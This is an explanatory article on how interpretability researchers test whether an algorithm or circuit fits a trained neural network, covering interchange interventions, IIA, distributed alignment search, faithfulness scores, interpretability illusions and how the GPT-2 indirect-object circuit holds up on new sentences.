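# When an algorithm fits a neural network only on some inputs

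## What it means for an algorithm to fit a trained network

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Anyone with access to a trained network can read every weight, but a person cannot tell from a list of millions or billions of weights how the network arrives at its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for an explanation that a person can follow. Often they propose that the network computes a short algorithm, such as "compare the first two items, compare the last two, then compare the results".

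Correct outputs don't show which algorithm a network uses, because many algorithms compute the same function. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers correctly. It might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, and its outputs would be the same. Researchers therefore also change a value inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the proposed algorithm. They do this on a chosen set of inputs, and an algorithm that passes on those inputs can fail on others.

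### Networks and algorithms as causal models

These experiments are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) sets out in full mathematical form. The theory's basic object is a causal model, which consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. To run the model, one fixes the input variables and computes the others in order. To intervene on the model, one replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and runs the rest as before.

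A neural network meets this definition. Its variables are the numbers its units produce, called activations, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and fixed functions. A high-level algorithm is also a causal model, but a small one with a few named intermediate variables, such as "the first two items are equal".

An alignment pairs each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network said to carry it, and specifies how to translate that part's activations into the variable's values. The comparison ignores units that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under a given alignment if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

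### A network built by hand to compare two pairs

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network whose weights they chose themselves. It solves a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "match" if the pairs show the same relation, that is, if both pairs are equal or both are unequal, and "no match" otherwise. The natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

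- B₁ is true if the first pair is equal.
- B₂ is true if the second pair is equal.
- The answer is "match" if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

The original network represents each object by two numbers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a smaller version with one number per object, so readers can do all the arithmetic by hand. The paper states the algorithm for inputs of 0 and 1, but the network's equations also work for many other numbers.

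The network uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, the four units of the first layer compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero, so their sum is the absolute difference s = |x₁ − x₂|. In the same way h₃ + h₄ gives t = |x₃ − x₄|. The second layer computes ReLU(s − t), ReLU(t − s), s and t, and the first two of these add up to |s − t|. The output unit then computes

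ReLU( |s − t| − 0.99(s + t) ).

A value of zero or less inside the brackets means "match". If both pairs are equal, s and t are zero, so the output is zero. If only the second pair is equal, t is zero and the expression equals 0.01s, which is positive, so the answer is "no match". If both pairs are unequal, the subtracted term is normally larger than |s − t| and the answer is "match", but for some large numbers it is smaller and the network wrongly answers "no match".

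Geiger, Harding and Icard print these two weights as +0.99, but the sign should evidently be negative. With positive weights, the output would be positive whenever either pair was unequal, and the network would miss every match between two unequal pairs. The output formula in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts both terms, and the code accompanying that article, Geiger's *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, sets the weights to −0.999999.

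The alignment assigns B₁ to the units h₁ and h₂. B₁ counts as true when the two units have equal values, which happens only when both are zero. The alignment assigns B₂ to h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and it assigns the answer to the output unit. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

### Swapping internal values

The standard test of an alignment is the interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations of one part, then runs it on the base, overwriting that part with the recorded activations and letting the remaining layers compute as usual. The researcher also runs the algorithm on the base, but sets the aligned variable to the value it has on the source. If the alignment is right, the network and the algorithm give the same output.

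Take (3, 3, 5, 2) as the base and (7, 1, 4, 4) as the source, and swap the units that carry B₁.

| | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer units | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 3, 0 |
| s and t | 0 and 3 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 3 |
| Output before the last ReLU | 0.03 | 0.06 | −5.91 |
| Network's answer | no match | no match | match |
| B₁ and B₂ in the algorithm | true, false | false, true | false, false |
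| Algorithm's answer | no match | no match | match |

Neither input gives "match" without the swap, so the swap cannot have simply copied the source's answer to the base. The new answer comes from combining the source's first pair with the base's second pair, as the algorithm predicts.

If the alignment is wrong, the network and the algorithm will give different answers after some swaps. Suppose a researcher had assigned B₁ to h₁ alone. The swap above would still succeed, because h₂ is zero on both inputs, but a swap with (1, 7, 4, 4) as the source would fail. On that source, the difference of 6 appears in h₂ and h₁ is zero, so copying h₁ changes nothing. The network still answers "no match", while the algorithm now answers "match".

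Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, turns such results into a score:

IIA = (swaps on which network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (all swaps tried).

The faulty alignment scores 0.5 over the two sources just described, and the correct one scores 1. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define IIA as an average over a probability distribution of interventions, so someone has to choose which swaps to include and how often each occurs. If base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and IIA measures only how often the algorithm's and the network's outputs agree.

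For their own network, the set of swaps is finite. Three possible shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, which make 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them. The guarantee covers only those 81 inputs, because the translation from activations to B₁ and B₂ is defined only for activations that those inputs produce.

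Large language models rarely reach such scores on arithmetic. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models add two-digit numbers with a "carry the one" variable. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the swap should replace a carry of 1 with a carry of 0, changing the answer from 42 to 32. The best alignment they found had an IIA of 65 percent in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 44 percent in Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B. Both figures exclude examples in which the model got the base or the source wrong.

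### Finding the part that carries a variable

The builders of the hand-built network knew where to look for each variable, but nobody knows this for a trained network. A variable there may be spread across many units that also carry other variables.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a two-unit network that computes "p and q". Its first layer rotates the input (p, q) by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both. The network then adds the two units, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive, which gives the correct answer on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher assumes that the first unit carries p, and replaces its value on the base input "p false, q true" with its value on the source input "both true". The units become roughly 0.60 and 0.94, the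 output is −0.26 and the network answers "false", while the algorithm, with p and q now both true, answers "true". The network still computes with p and q separately, but neither corresponds to a single unit. If the researcher first rotates the two activations back by 20 degrees, p and q appear as separate coordinates. Replacing the first coordinate and then undoing that rotation makes the network answer "true", as the algorithm does.

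Distributed alignment search automates this. It searches for a rotation of a layer's activations after which some of the rotated coordinates, which span a subspace, encode the variable. It starts from a random rotation, performs swaps in the rotated coordinates, compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

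Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. In the first layer, the search found alignments for the two equality variables with an IIA of up to 1.00, whereas a brute-force search over groups of neighboring units reached only 0.60. In the third layer, the best learned alignment scored 0.53, little better than guessing between two answers. They also tested an alternative algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. Both algorithms compute the right answer on every input, so no test of outputs could tell them apart. Swaps could still distinguish them, because the alternative's best IIA in the first layer was only 0.52.

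A search this flexible may also find structure that training did not produce. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this by running it on networks with random weights, which perform the task at chance. In small networks, the search could not raise IIA. When they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, IIA rose, because a large enough set of random mechanisms includes some that the search can use by finding the right rotation. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of learned structure when the searched layer is small relative to the input, or when a random network of the same size scores low.

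### Circuits and the faithfulness score

Much of the literature instead explains a network's behavior with a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for that behavior. The components may be whole layers, single units or attention heads, which are the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. Identifying a circuit shows which components matter but not what they compute, although researchers often go on to describe the circuit's workings as an algorithm.

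To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, which means overwriting the other activations with uninformative values. One common choice is mean ablation, which sets each activation to its average over a dataset. Another is to use activations from a different input, as in an interchange intervention. They then measure how much of the behavior survives. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness score of a circuit C in a network N as

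f = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) ÷ ( m(N) − m(∅) ).

Here m measures performance on the task, usually as the gap between the scores that the model gives to two competing answers, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A faithfulness score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the performance, and 1 means it produces the same gap as the full network. Suppose a model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", and the gap is 4.0 in the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness score is then 3.4 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.89. The score can exceed 1 if some of the ablated components pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

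In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this example in a test of subject-verb agreement. For each of four sentence patterns, they found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B from 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 others. About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The evaluation sentences followed the same patterns as the discovery sentences, so the test did not measure how the circuits behave on ordinary text.

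*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that the faithfulness score measures how much performance a circuit can support, but the intact model may depend on the circuit much less, because other components can compensate when researchers remove it. Arora and colleagues therefore also ablate the circuit and check that performance collapses. Mean ablation, which sets every component outside the circuit to its average activation, may also put the network in a state that no real input produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends the method by arguing that such states should harm performance far more often than they help it. It concedes that its circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

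Papers also define faithfulness differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures it as a divergence between the output probabilities of the model and those of the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0 instead of 1. Figures from different papers are comparable only when the papers use the same measure and the same type of ablation.

### Inputs on which the fit may fail

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and the faithfulness score both measure fit, the agreement between a network and a proposed explanation of it, on particular inputs. A breakdown is a disagreement between the network and the explanation on inputs outside the set where they were found to agree.

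An off-distribution input differs in kind from the inputs researchers used to find the algorithm or circuit. If they had studied the equality network only on whole numbers from 0 to 9, an input containing 5,000 would be off-distribution, even if the network handled it correctly.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has searched for or constructed so that the network and the explanation disagree, or so that the network makes a mistake. It may still look ordinary and lie well within the range of inputs already tested.

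Mueller and colleagues use "counterfactual input" to mean the source input in an interchange intervention, such as (7, 1, 4, 4) above. The input itself is ordinary, but the swap is counterfactual because it shows what the network would have done if one internal part had taken the value it has on another input.

When an algorithm matches a network on some inputs but not others, researchers interpret the mismatch in two ways. One interpretation is that the algorithm does explain the network, but only under a domain restriction, a stated limit on the inputs the claim covers. Many scientific generalizations are similarly limited and hold only *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. The other interpretation is that the algorithm was never the network's mechanism, and the earlier agreement resulted from the choice of inputs.

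## Measured fit depends on the inputs and interventions chosen

A fit score depends on which inputs the researcher runs and which internal values they change. Different choices can turn a near-perfect score into a poor one.

### Fit as an average over two distributions

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as a special case of a broader measure of approximate fit. That measure needs a distribution of interventions, a way to score the distance between the network's result and the algorithm's, and a statistic that combines the scores into one number. For IIA, the statistic is the mean. Beckers and colleagues had earlier proposed taking the largest distance over all interventions, which doesn't require assigning the interventions probabilities.

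The mean and maximum errors can suggest very different levels of fit. One example in *Causal Abstraction* compares ordinary addition with an algorithm that first rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the algorithm adds 10 and 20 to get 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and 0 otherwise. Across all 100 pairs, the mean error is therefore 4.5 and the maximum is 10. If every number tested ends in a digit below 5, both are 0.

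Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the score with both distributions in view:

F = 1 − E[ Z(X, I) ], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

X is an input, or a pair of inputs, drawn from the distribution D, and I is an intervention drawn from the distribution Π. Z is 1 if the network and its explanation give different outputs and 0 if they agree, so F is the IIA. Other tests, such as how much of a behavior a circuit restores, use the same setup but replace Z with a different score between 0 and 1. A reported F of 0.98 is incomplete without D and Π.

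Asiaee shows how much Π matters with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The network has two hidden layers of 512 units and classifies more than 98 percent of test images correctly. The proposed explanations are smaller networks that keep only some units of the second hidden layer. One method, which Asiaee calls soft interventions, merges units using learned linear formulas. Another keeps the units whose activations vary most, and a third keeps units at random.

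Each test runs two images through both the original and the compressed network. In each network, it copies the values of some units from one image's run into the other's. It then checks whether the two networks output the same digit. The test copies each retained unit's value with the same probability p. With 256 units, it copies about 26 values when p = 0.1 and about 128 when p = 0.5.

| How the 256 units were obtained | F at p = 0.1 | F at p = 0.5 |
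|---|---|---|
| Soft interventions | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Most variable units | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

The networks are identical in both columns. The comparison between methods also changes with p. With 128 units, soft interventions score 0.956 at p = 0.1, against 0.917 for the most variable units. At p = 0.5 the scores are 0.483 and 0.493, well within the margin of error of 0.046. The definition of agreement also matters at larger p. Asiaee compared the same-digit criterion with one based on the output probabilities and found no detectable difference for p up to 0.2. At p = 0.5, the same-digit criterion gave 0.674 and the other 0.578.

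Researchers often stop testing when the results look good, or concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Both habits bias a simple average. Asiaee corrects for early stopping with confidence intervals that hold at every sample size at once, and for targeted testing by reweighting the results. If a type of swap makes up 1 percent of Π but 20 percent of the tests, each such test gets a weight of one twentieth. With these methods, 93 tests were enough to establish with 95 percent confidence that the soft-intervention network scores at least 0.90 at p = 0.1. So few tests are enough because the claim is about an average, and they could easily miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand swaps. Asiaee also notes that a precise estimate of F does not show whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

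### One failure in a million

The hand-built equality network shows how rare a failure can be. It answers "no match" whenever |s − t| − 0.99(s + t) is positive, where s and t are the differences within the two pairs. If both pairs are unequal and s is the larger difference, the expression equals 0.01s − 1.99t, so the network wrongly answers "no match" only when s is more than 199 times t.

On whole numbers from 0 to 199, this never happens, because s is at most 199 and t is at least 1. The network is right on all 1.6 billion inputs. It also matches the algorithm on every swap, since swapping the units for B₁ only combines the source's s with the base's t. The IIA is therefore 1 in exact arithmetic.

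Adding the number 200 is enough to make the network and the algorithm disagree. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), s is 200 and t is 1, so the expression is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. Both pairs are unequal, so the algorithm outputs "match", but the network outputs "no match".

Such inputs are rare. For s to be 200, the first pair must be (200, 0) or (0, 200). For t to be 1, the second pair must be neighboring numbers, which allows 400 ordered pairs and so 800 inputs. Exchanging the two pairs gives 800 more. In total, 1,600 of the 201⁴ (about 1.6 billion) inputs fail, or roughly one in a million. Swaps fail at the same rate if base and source are both uniformly random. A researcher who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 99 percent chance of seeing no failures.

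A different choice of inputs can put the score almost anywhere:

| Inputs | Share on which network and algorithm agree |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 0 to 199, uniform | 1 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 200, uniform | 0.999999 |
| Real numbers between 0 and 1, uniform | 0.993 |
| Only inputs with one difference of 200 and one of 1 | 0 |

About one input in 150 fails in the third row, even though no number there is larger than 1. Two real numbers can be arbitrarily close together, so one difference can easily be more than 199 times the other. The network fails because of the ratio of the differences, but a researcher who had only seen the failure at 200 might wrongly blame large numbers.

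Average agreement is the share of tests that succeed under a stated distribution, and the table gives four such averages. Worst-case agreement depends on whether any input in a set causes a disagreement, and how large the disagreement can get. Random sampling is a poor way to test this. Adversarial search is better, and researchers have used it on circuits in language models. But even if a thorough search finds no failure, one may still exist.

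Only a proof rules that out. For the equality network, the proof takes one line. If s is at most 199 and t is at least 1, then 0.01s cannot exceed 1.99t. By the same inequality, the network and the algorithm agree exactly when at least one pair is equal or neither difference is more than 199 times the other. An average does not show where failures lie, and it can also hide that a network handles separate groups of inputs by different mechanisms.

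### Proving agreement throughout a region

Nobody can derive such an inequality by hand for a trained network with thousands of units. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification software instead. Let N(z) be the network's output on an input z, and C(z) the output of a circuit when fixed values replace all activations outside it. They define the circuit as input-robust on a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

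‖C(z) − N(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

The region Z consists of all inputs within a small distance of some chosen images, so it contains infinitely many points. To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues attach a copy of the circuit to the original network so that both receive the same input. Software then tries to prove that no input in Z makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

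For comparison, they ran the same search using a check on sampled inputs instead of the proof. They used small image classifiers and repeated the search on 100 batches of images from each dataset. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), GTSRB (traffic signs), and TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft). Components were single units for MNIST and filters for the other datasets. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern across an image.

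| Dataset | Input-robust circuits with sampling | Mean size, sampling | Mean size, proof | Mean time, sampling | Mean time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All circuits from the proof-based search are input-robust because the search accepts no others. The experiment shows how often sampling misses the problem, and that robust circuits have on average only one to three more components. The failures occur on inputs within a small distance of the images on which the researchers found the circuit.

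Hadad and colleagues also call a circuit patching-robust if its output on a fixed reference image stays within δ of the network's output when the activations outside the circuit take any values that the network produces on a continuous region of inputs. Depending on the dataset, 38 to 58 percent of the circuits they found by setting outside activations to zero met this condition, as did 33 to 63 percent of those found with mean ablation. A circuit's faithfulness score can therefore depend on which values replace the activations outside it.

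A proof removes the uncertainty of sampling but still applies only to the stated region and tolerance. Proving fit also takes a lot of computation, and current verification tools cannot handle the largest models.

Even agreement on every possible input may not determine which mechanism a network uses. In one of Hadad and colleagues' examples, a network receives two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six components by "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network's output always equals x₂. One component outputs x₂, so it forms a matching circuit on its own. Two others output x₁ and "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", which combine to give x₂, so they form another. Both circuits match the network on all four possible inputs, and they share no components.

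### Swaps that create states no input produces

The failure at (200, 0, 1, 0) occurs on an ordinary input, without any intervention inside the network. An intervention may itself cause other failures. Copying h₁ and h₂ together in the equality network avoids this problem, because the resulting state is always the one the network would reach on an input made of the source's first pair and the base's second pair.

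Copying h₁ alone can put the network in a state that no input produces, because on any input at most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero. Take (1, 4, 5, 5) as the base, where h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3, and (6, 3, 5, 5) as the source, where h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0. Copying h₁ from the source into the base leaves both units at 3. The alignment maps equal values to "the first pair is equal", so the algorithm predicts "match". The later layers add the two values, treat the first pair as differing by 6, and answer "no match". This disagreement is not evidence about how the network compares pairs that it can actually receive.

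The low MNIST scores at p = 0.5 are also hard to interpret. Combining 128 unit values from one image with 128 from another may produce activations unlike those from any single image. The compressed network might describe the original poorly, or the swaps might make both networks behave abnormally.

An unnatural state can also make a wrong alignment look right. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first also holds x but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is zero on every input.

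Suppose a researcher swaps the sum h₁ + h₂ and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ unchanged. This is a swap along a single direction, the kind that distributed alignment search looks for.

| | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Run on 1 (base) | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Run on 5 (source) | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping h₁ + h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Both swaps change the output to 5, and both would work for any pair of inputs, so both alignments have a perfect IIA. But the network doesn't normally use h₁ + h₂ to compute its output. Swapping h₁ + h₂ uses information in the disconnected first unit to activate the second, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant. They describe the apparent success as an interpretability illusion.

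They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. Each test sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then names one again as the giver of an object. It stops before naming the recipient, and the model has to supply the other name. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, an ordinary layer of units, lies between these heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

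Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in that MLP layer that seemed to carry the position signal. Swapping along it reduced the gap between the scores of the two names by 46.7 percent on average. Two checks spoke against the direction:

- Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights multiply to zero. This part cannot influence anything by itself, yet without it the reduction fell to 13.5 percent.
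- They swapped the layer's entire activation, which should transfer any signal it carries. The gap grew by 8 percent.

They ran similar checks on a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The reduction was 140.7 percent for the direction, 127.5 percent after removing the part that has no effect on the name-copying heads, and 123.6 percent for the entire activation. Above 100 percent, the model scores the wrong name higher on average. The residual-stream direction therefore seems to actually carry the signal.

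Makelov and colleagues evaluated both directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so memorized examples do not explain the MLP result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones. Success on new inputs from the same distribution therefore does not rule out this error.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how a network's activations are arranged. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a sound direction may well include such a part. To show this, they apply the removal check to the third unit in the copying network. Removing the part that the output weights cancel shrinks the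 direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the check would reject the one unit that carries the signal.

This calculation depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for a direction of length 1, and stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length makes the swap give 5 again. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. Their objection to the check still holds here, because the remainder of the direction for h₁ + h₂ differs only in length. The check rejects both directions without rescaling and accepts both with it.

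Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction in the copying network artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions' roles. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. The check also distinguishes better between the two directions in GPT-2, as the figures for each show.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. Swaps along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They add that a 50 percent reduction in the gap can be trivial, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the GPT-2 results, however, the average gap corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, and halving it would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with this much influence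 would together reverse the answer.

Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair, so a direction that merely makes the model return the source's answer would pass this test.

The two groups disagree more about terminology than about the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, they found an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP layer, and they also concluded that the MLP layer holds hardly any information about name position. A researcher who reports IIA would have discarded the MLP direction. But a high IIA does not rule out the problem in principle, since both alignments of the copying network score 1.

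### When a failed swap counts against the algorithm

An interchange intervention swaps in values from activations that inputs produce, but the result can be an activation that no input produces, as (3, 2, 1) is in the copying network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is the normal case. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions stay, by construction, within the set of activations that inputs produce.

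In Grant and colleagues' simplest argument, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of the source (r, 0) into the base (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and therefore outside the disc. They prove that some swaps will produce activations outside the natural set whatever its shape, unless it is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Aligned swaps in the equality network avoid the problem because every first pair can occur with every second pair.

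They also measured the effect for three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each method moved activations away from their natural distribution. They do not conclude that the published findings are wrong, because some departures are harmless. A change does not affect the network's output if it lies entirely in directions that the later layers ignore. For example, swapping h₃ in the copying network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but the mismatch is confined to the first unit and has no effect.

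A departure from natural activations does harm when it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a classifier with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A if the units' sum is positive. Class A inputs activate the first or second unit, class B inputs activate none, and no natural input activates the third. When a researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the activations of the two class B inputs, the answer for one of them changes to A as intended, but only because the third unit activates. Moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states reduces the sum to zero, and the answer returns to B.

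The same construction can make an algorithm falsely appear to stop fitting on some inputs. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a value v that stands for the context. After the intervention, the classifier answers A when v is below 0.75, but C when v is between 0.75 and 1. Without the intervention, no v below 1 leads to C. Someone who had tested only small values of v would report a perfect fit. If they then found failures at 0.8, they might conclude that the algorithm holds only in certain contexts, even though the intervention caused the failures.

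Whether a failure counts against the algorithm therefore depends on the network's state when it occurs. The failure at (200, 0, 1, 0) counts because it involves no intervention. A failed swap counts just as much if some input puts the network in the same state. For example, the equality network answers both the base (5, 5, 1, 0) and the source (200, 0, 3, 3) correctly, but fails when B₁ is swapped from the source into the base. The swap gives the first layer exactly the values it has on (200, 0, 1, 0). A failure also counts if the state is unnatural only in ways that don't affect later layers.

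If the unnatural part does affect the output, failed and successful swaps are equally weak evidence about how the network processes real inputs, so it would be inconsistent to excuse the failures but count the successes toward IIA. Failures matter more if the claim extends beyond real inputs. For example, an engineer who wants to use the algorithm to predict the effects of editing activations needs it to hold in the states the edits create, even unnatural ones.

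Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move activations from the natural distribution and repeat the interventions in varied contexts. They also suggest checking whether interventions activate any units that are inactive on natural inputs. To reduce this divergence, they add a penalty to distributed alignment search that pulls each swapped state toward the average of natural states with the same variable values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

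Grant and colleagues then tested whether such departures affect fit on new inputs. Using artificial data with ten classes, they fitted alignments on one group of classes and evaluated them on the others. Alignments fitted with the penalty alone scored higher on the new classes than those fitted in the usual way. Across 30 runs, larger departures during fitting went with lower IIA on the new classes, and the size of the departure accounted for 73 percent of the variation in IIA. At least in this artificial setting, the alignments' apparently limited domain was partly due to how the researchers had fitted them. They have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

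## How well published circuits hold on inputs they were not found on

Researchers usually find a circuit on sentences built from a few templates, then test it on more sentences from the same templates. Fewer have tested circuits on other kinds of sentences. The work from 2022 to 2024 deals mainly with one circuit in GPT-2 Small. In 2026, researchers compared circuits across 32 versions of four tasks in three models.

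### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues' test sentences for GPT-2 Small belong to a task called indirect object identification, in which the model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that the model solves it in three steps:

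1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They traced these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each head assigns a weight, called attention, to every word it draws on. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has occurred before. Inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that name-mover heads give to "John". The name-mover heads then copy the name they attend to most, "Mary". The remaining heads help detect the repetition, take over when name movers are ablated, or lower the score of the right answer.

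Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the repeated one. The gap averaged 3.56 on sentences from 15 templates, which means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. They then used mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names. The circuit kept 87 percent of the gap.

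They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the model to test whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike after random removals and after the removal of whole groups of heads. But a step-by-step search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's gap and the model's gap up to 3.09 apart. So even on the original sentences, the model could use parts that the circuit leaves out.

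Step 2 removes names that occur twice, so the model may fail when both names do. This happens if a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes just before John gives her something. The algorithm then removes both names and has nothing to output. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 on such sentences and on a control set whose extra sentence repeats John instead of Mary.

| Sentences | Average gap | Probability of the right name | Wrong name ahead |
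|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver (John) | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient (Mary) | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence does no harm by itself, so the algorithm pointed to a real weakness, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without it. But the algorithm did not predict how the model would answer. A model that ran only these three steps would favor neither name, yet GPT-2 still ranked the right one higher about 77 percent of the time.

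Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand these cases. They saw that the inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the sentences they had analyzed. They ran only the full model on the adversarial sentences, so they could not tell whether the circuit still matched it.

### A circuit that outperforms its model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote 200 sentences of each of three types. One type adds "Mary was happy" to the original sentence, and another adds both that and "Mary sat on a bench". Their faithfulness score is the circuit's gap divided by the model's gap.

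| Mentions of the recipient | Model's gap | Circuit's gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model does worse with each extra mention, but the circuit's performance barely changes. On these sentences, the circuit matches neither the model nor the algorithm it supposedly runs, which should fail on them.

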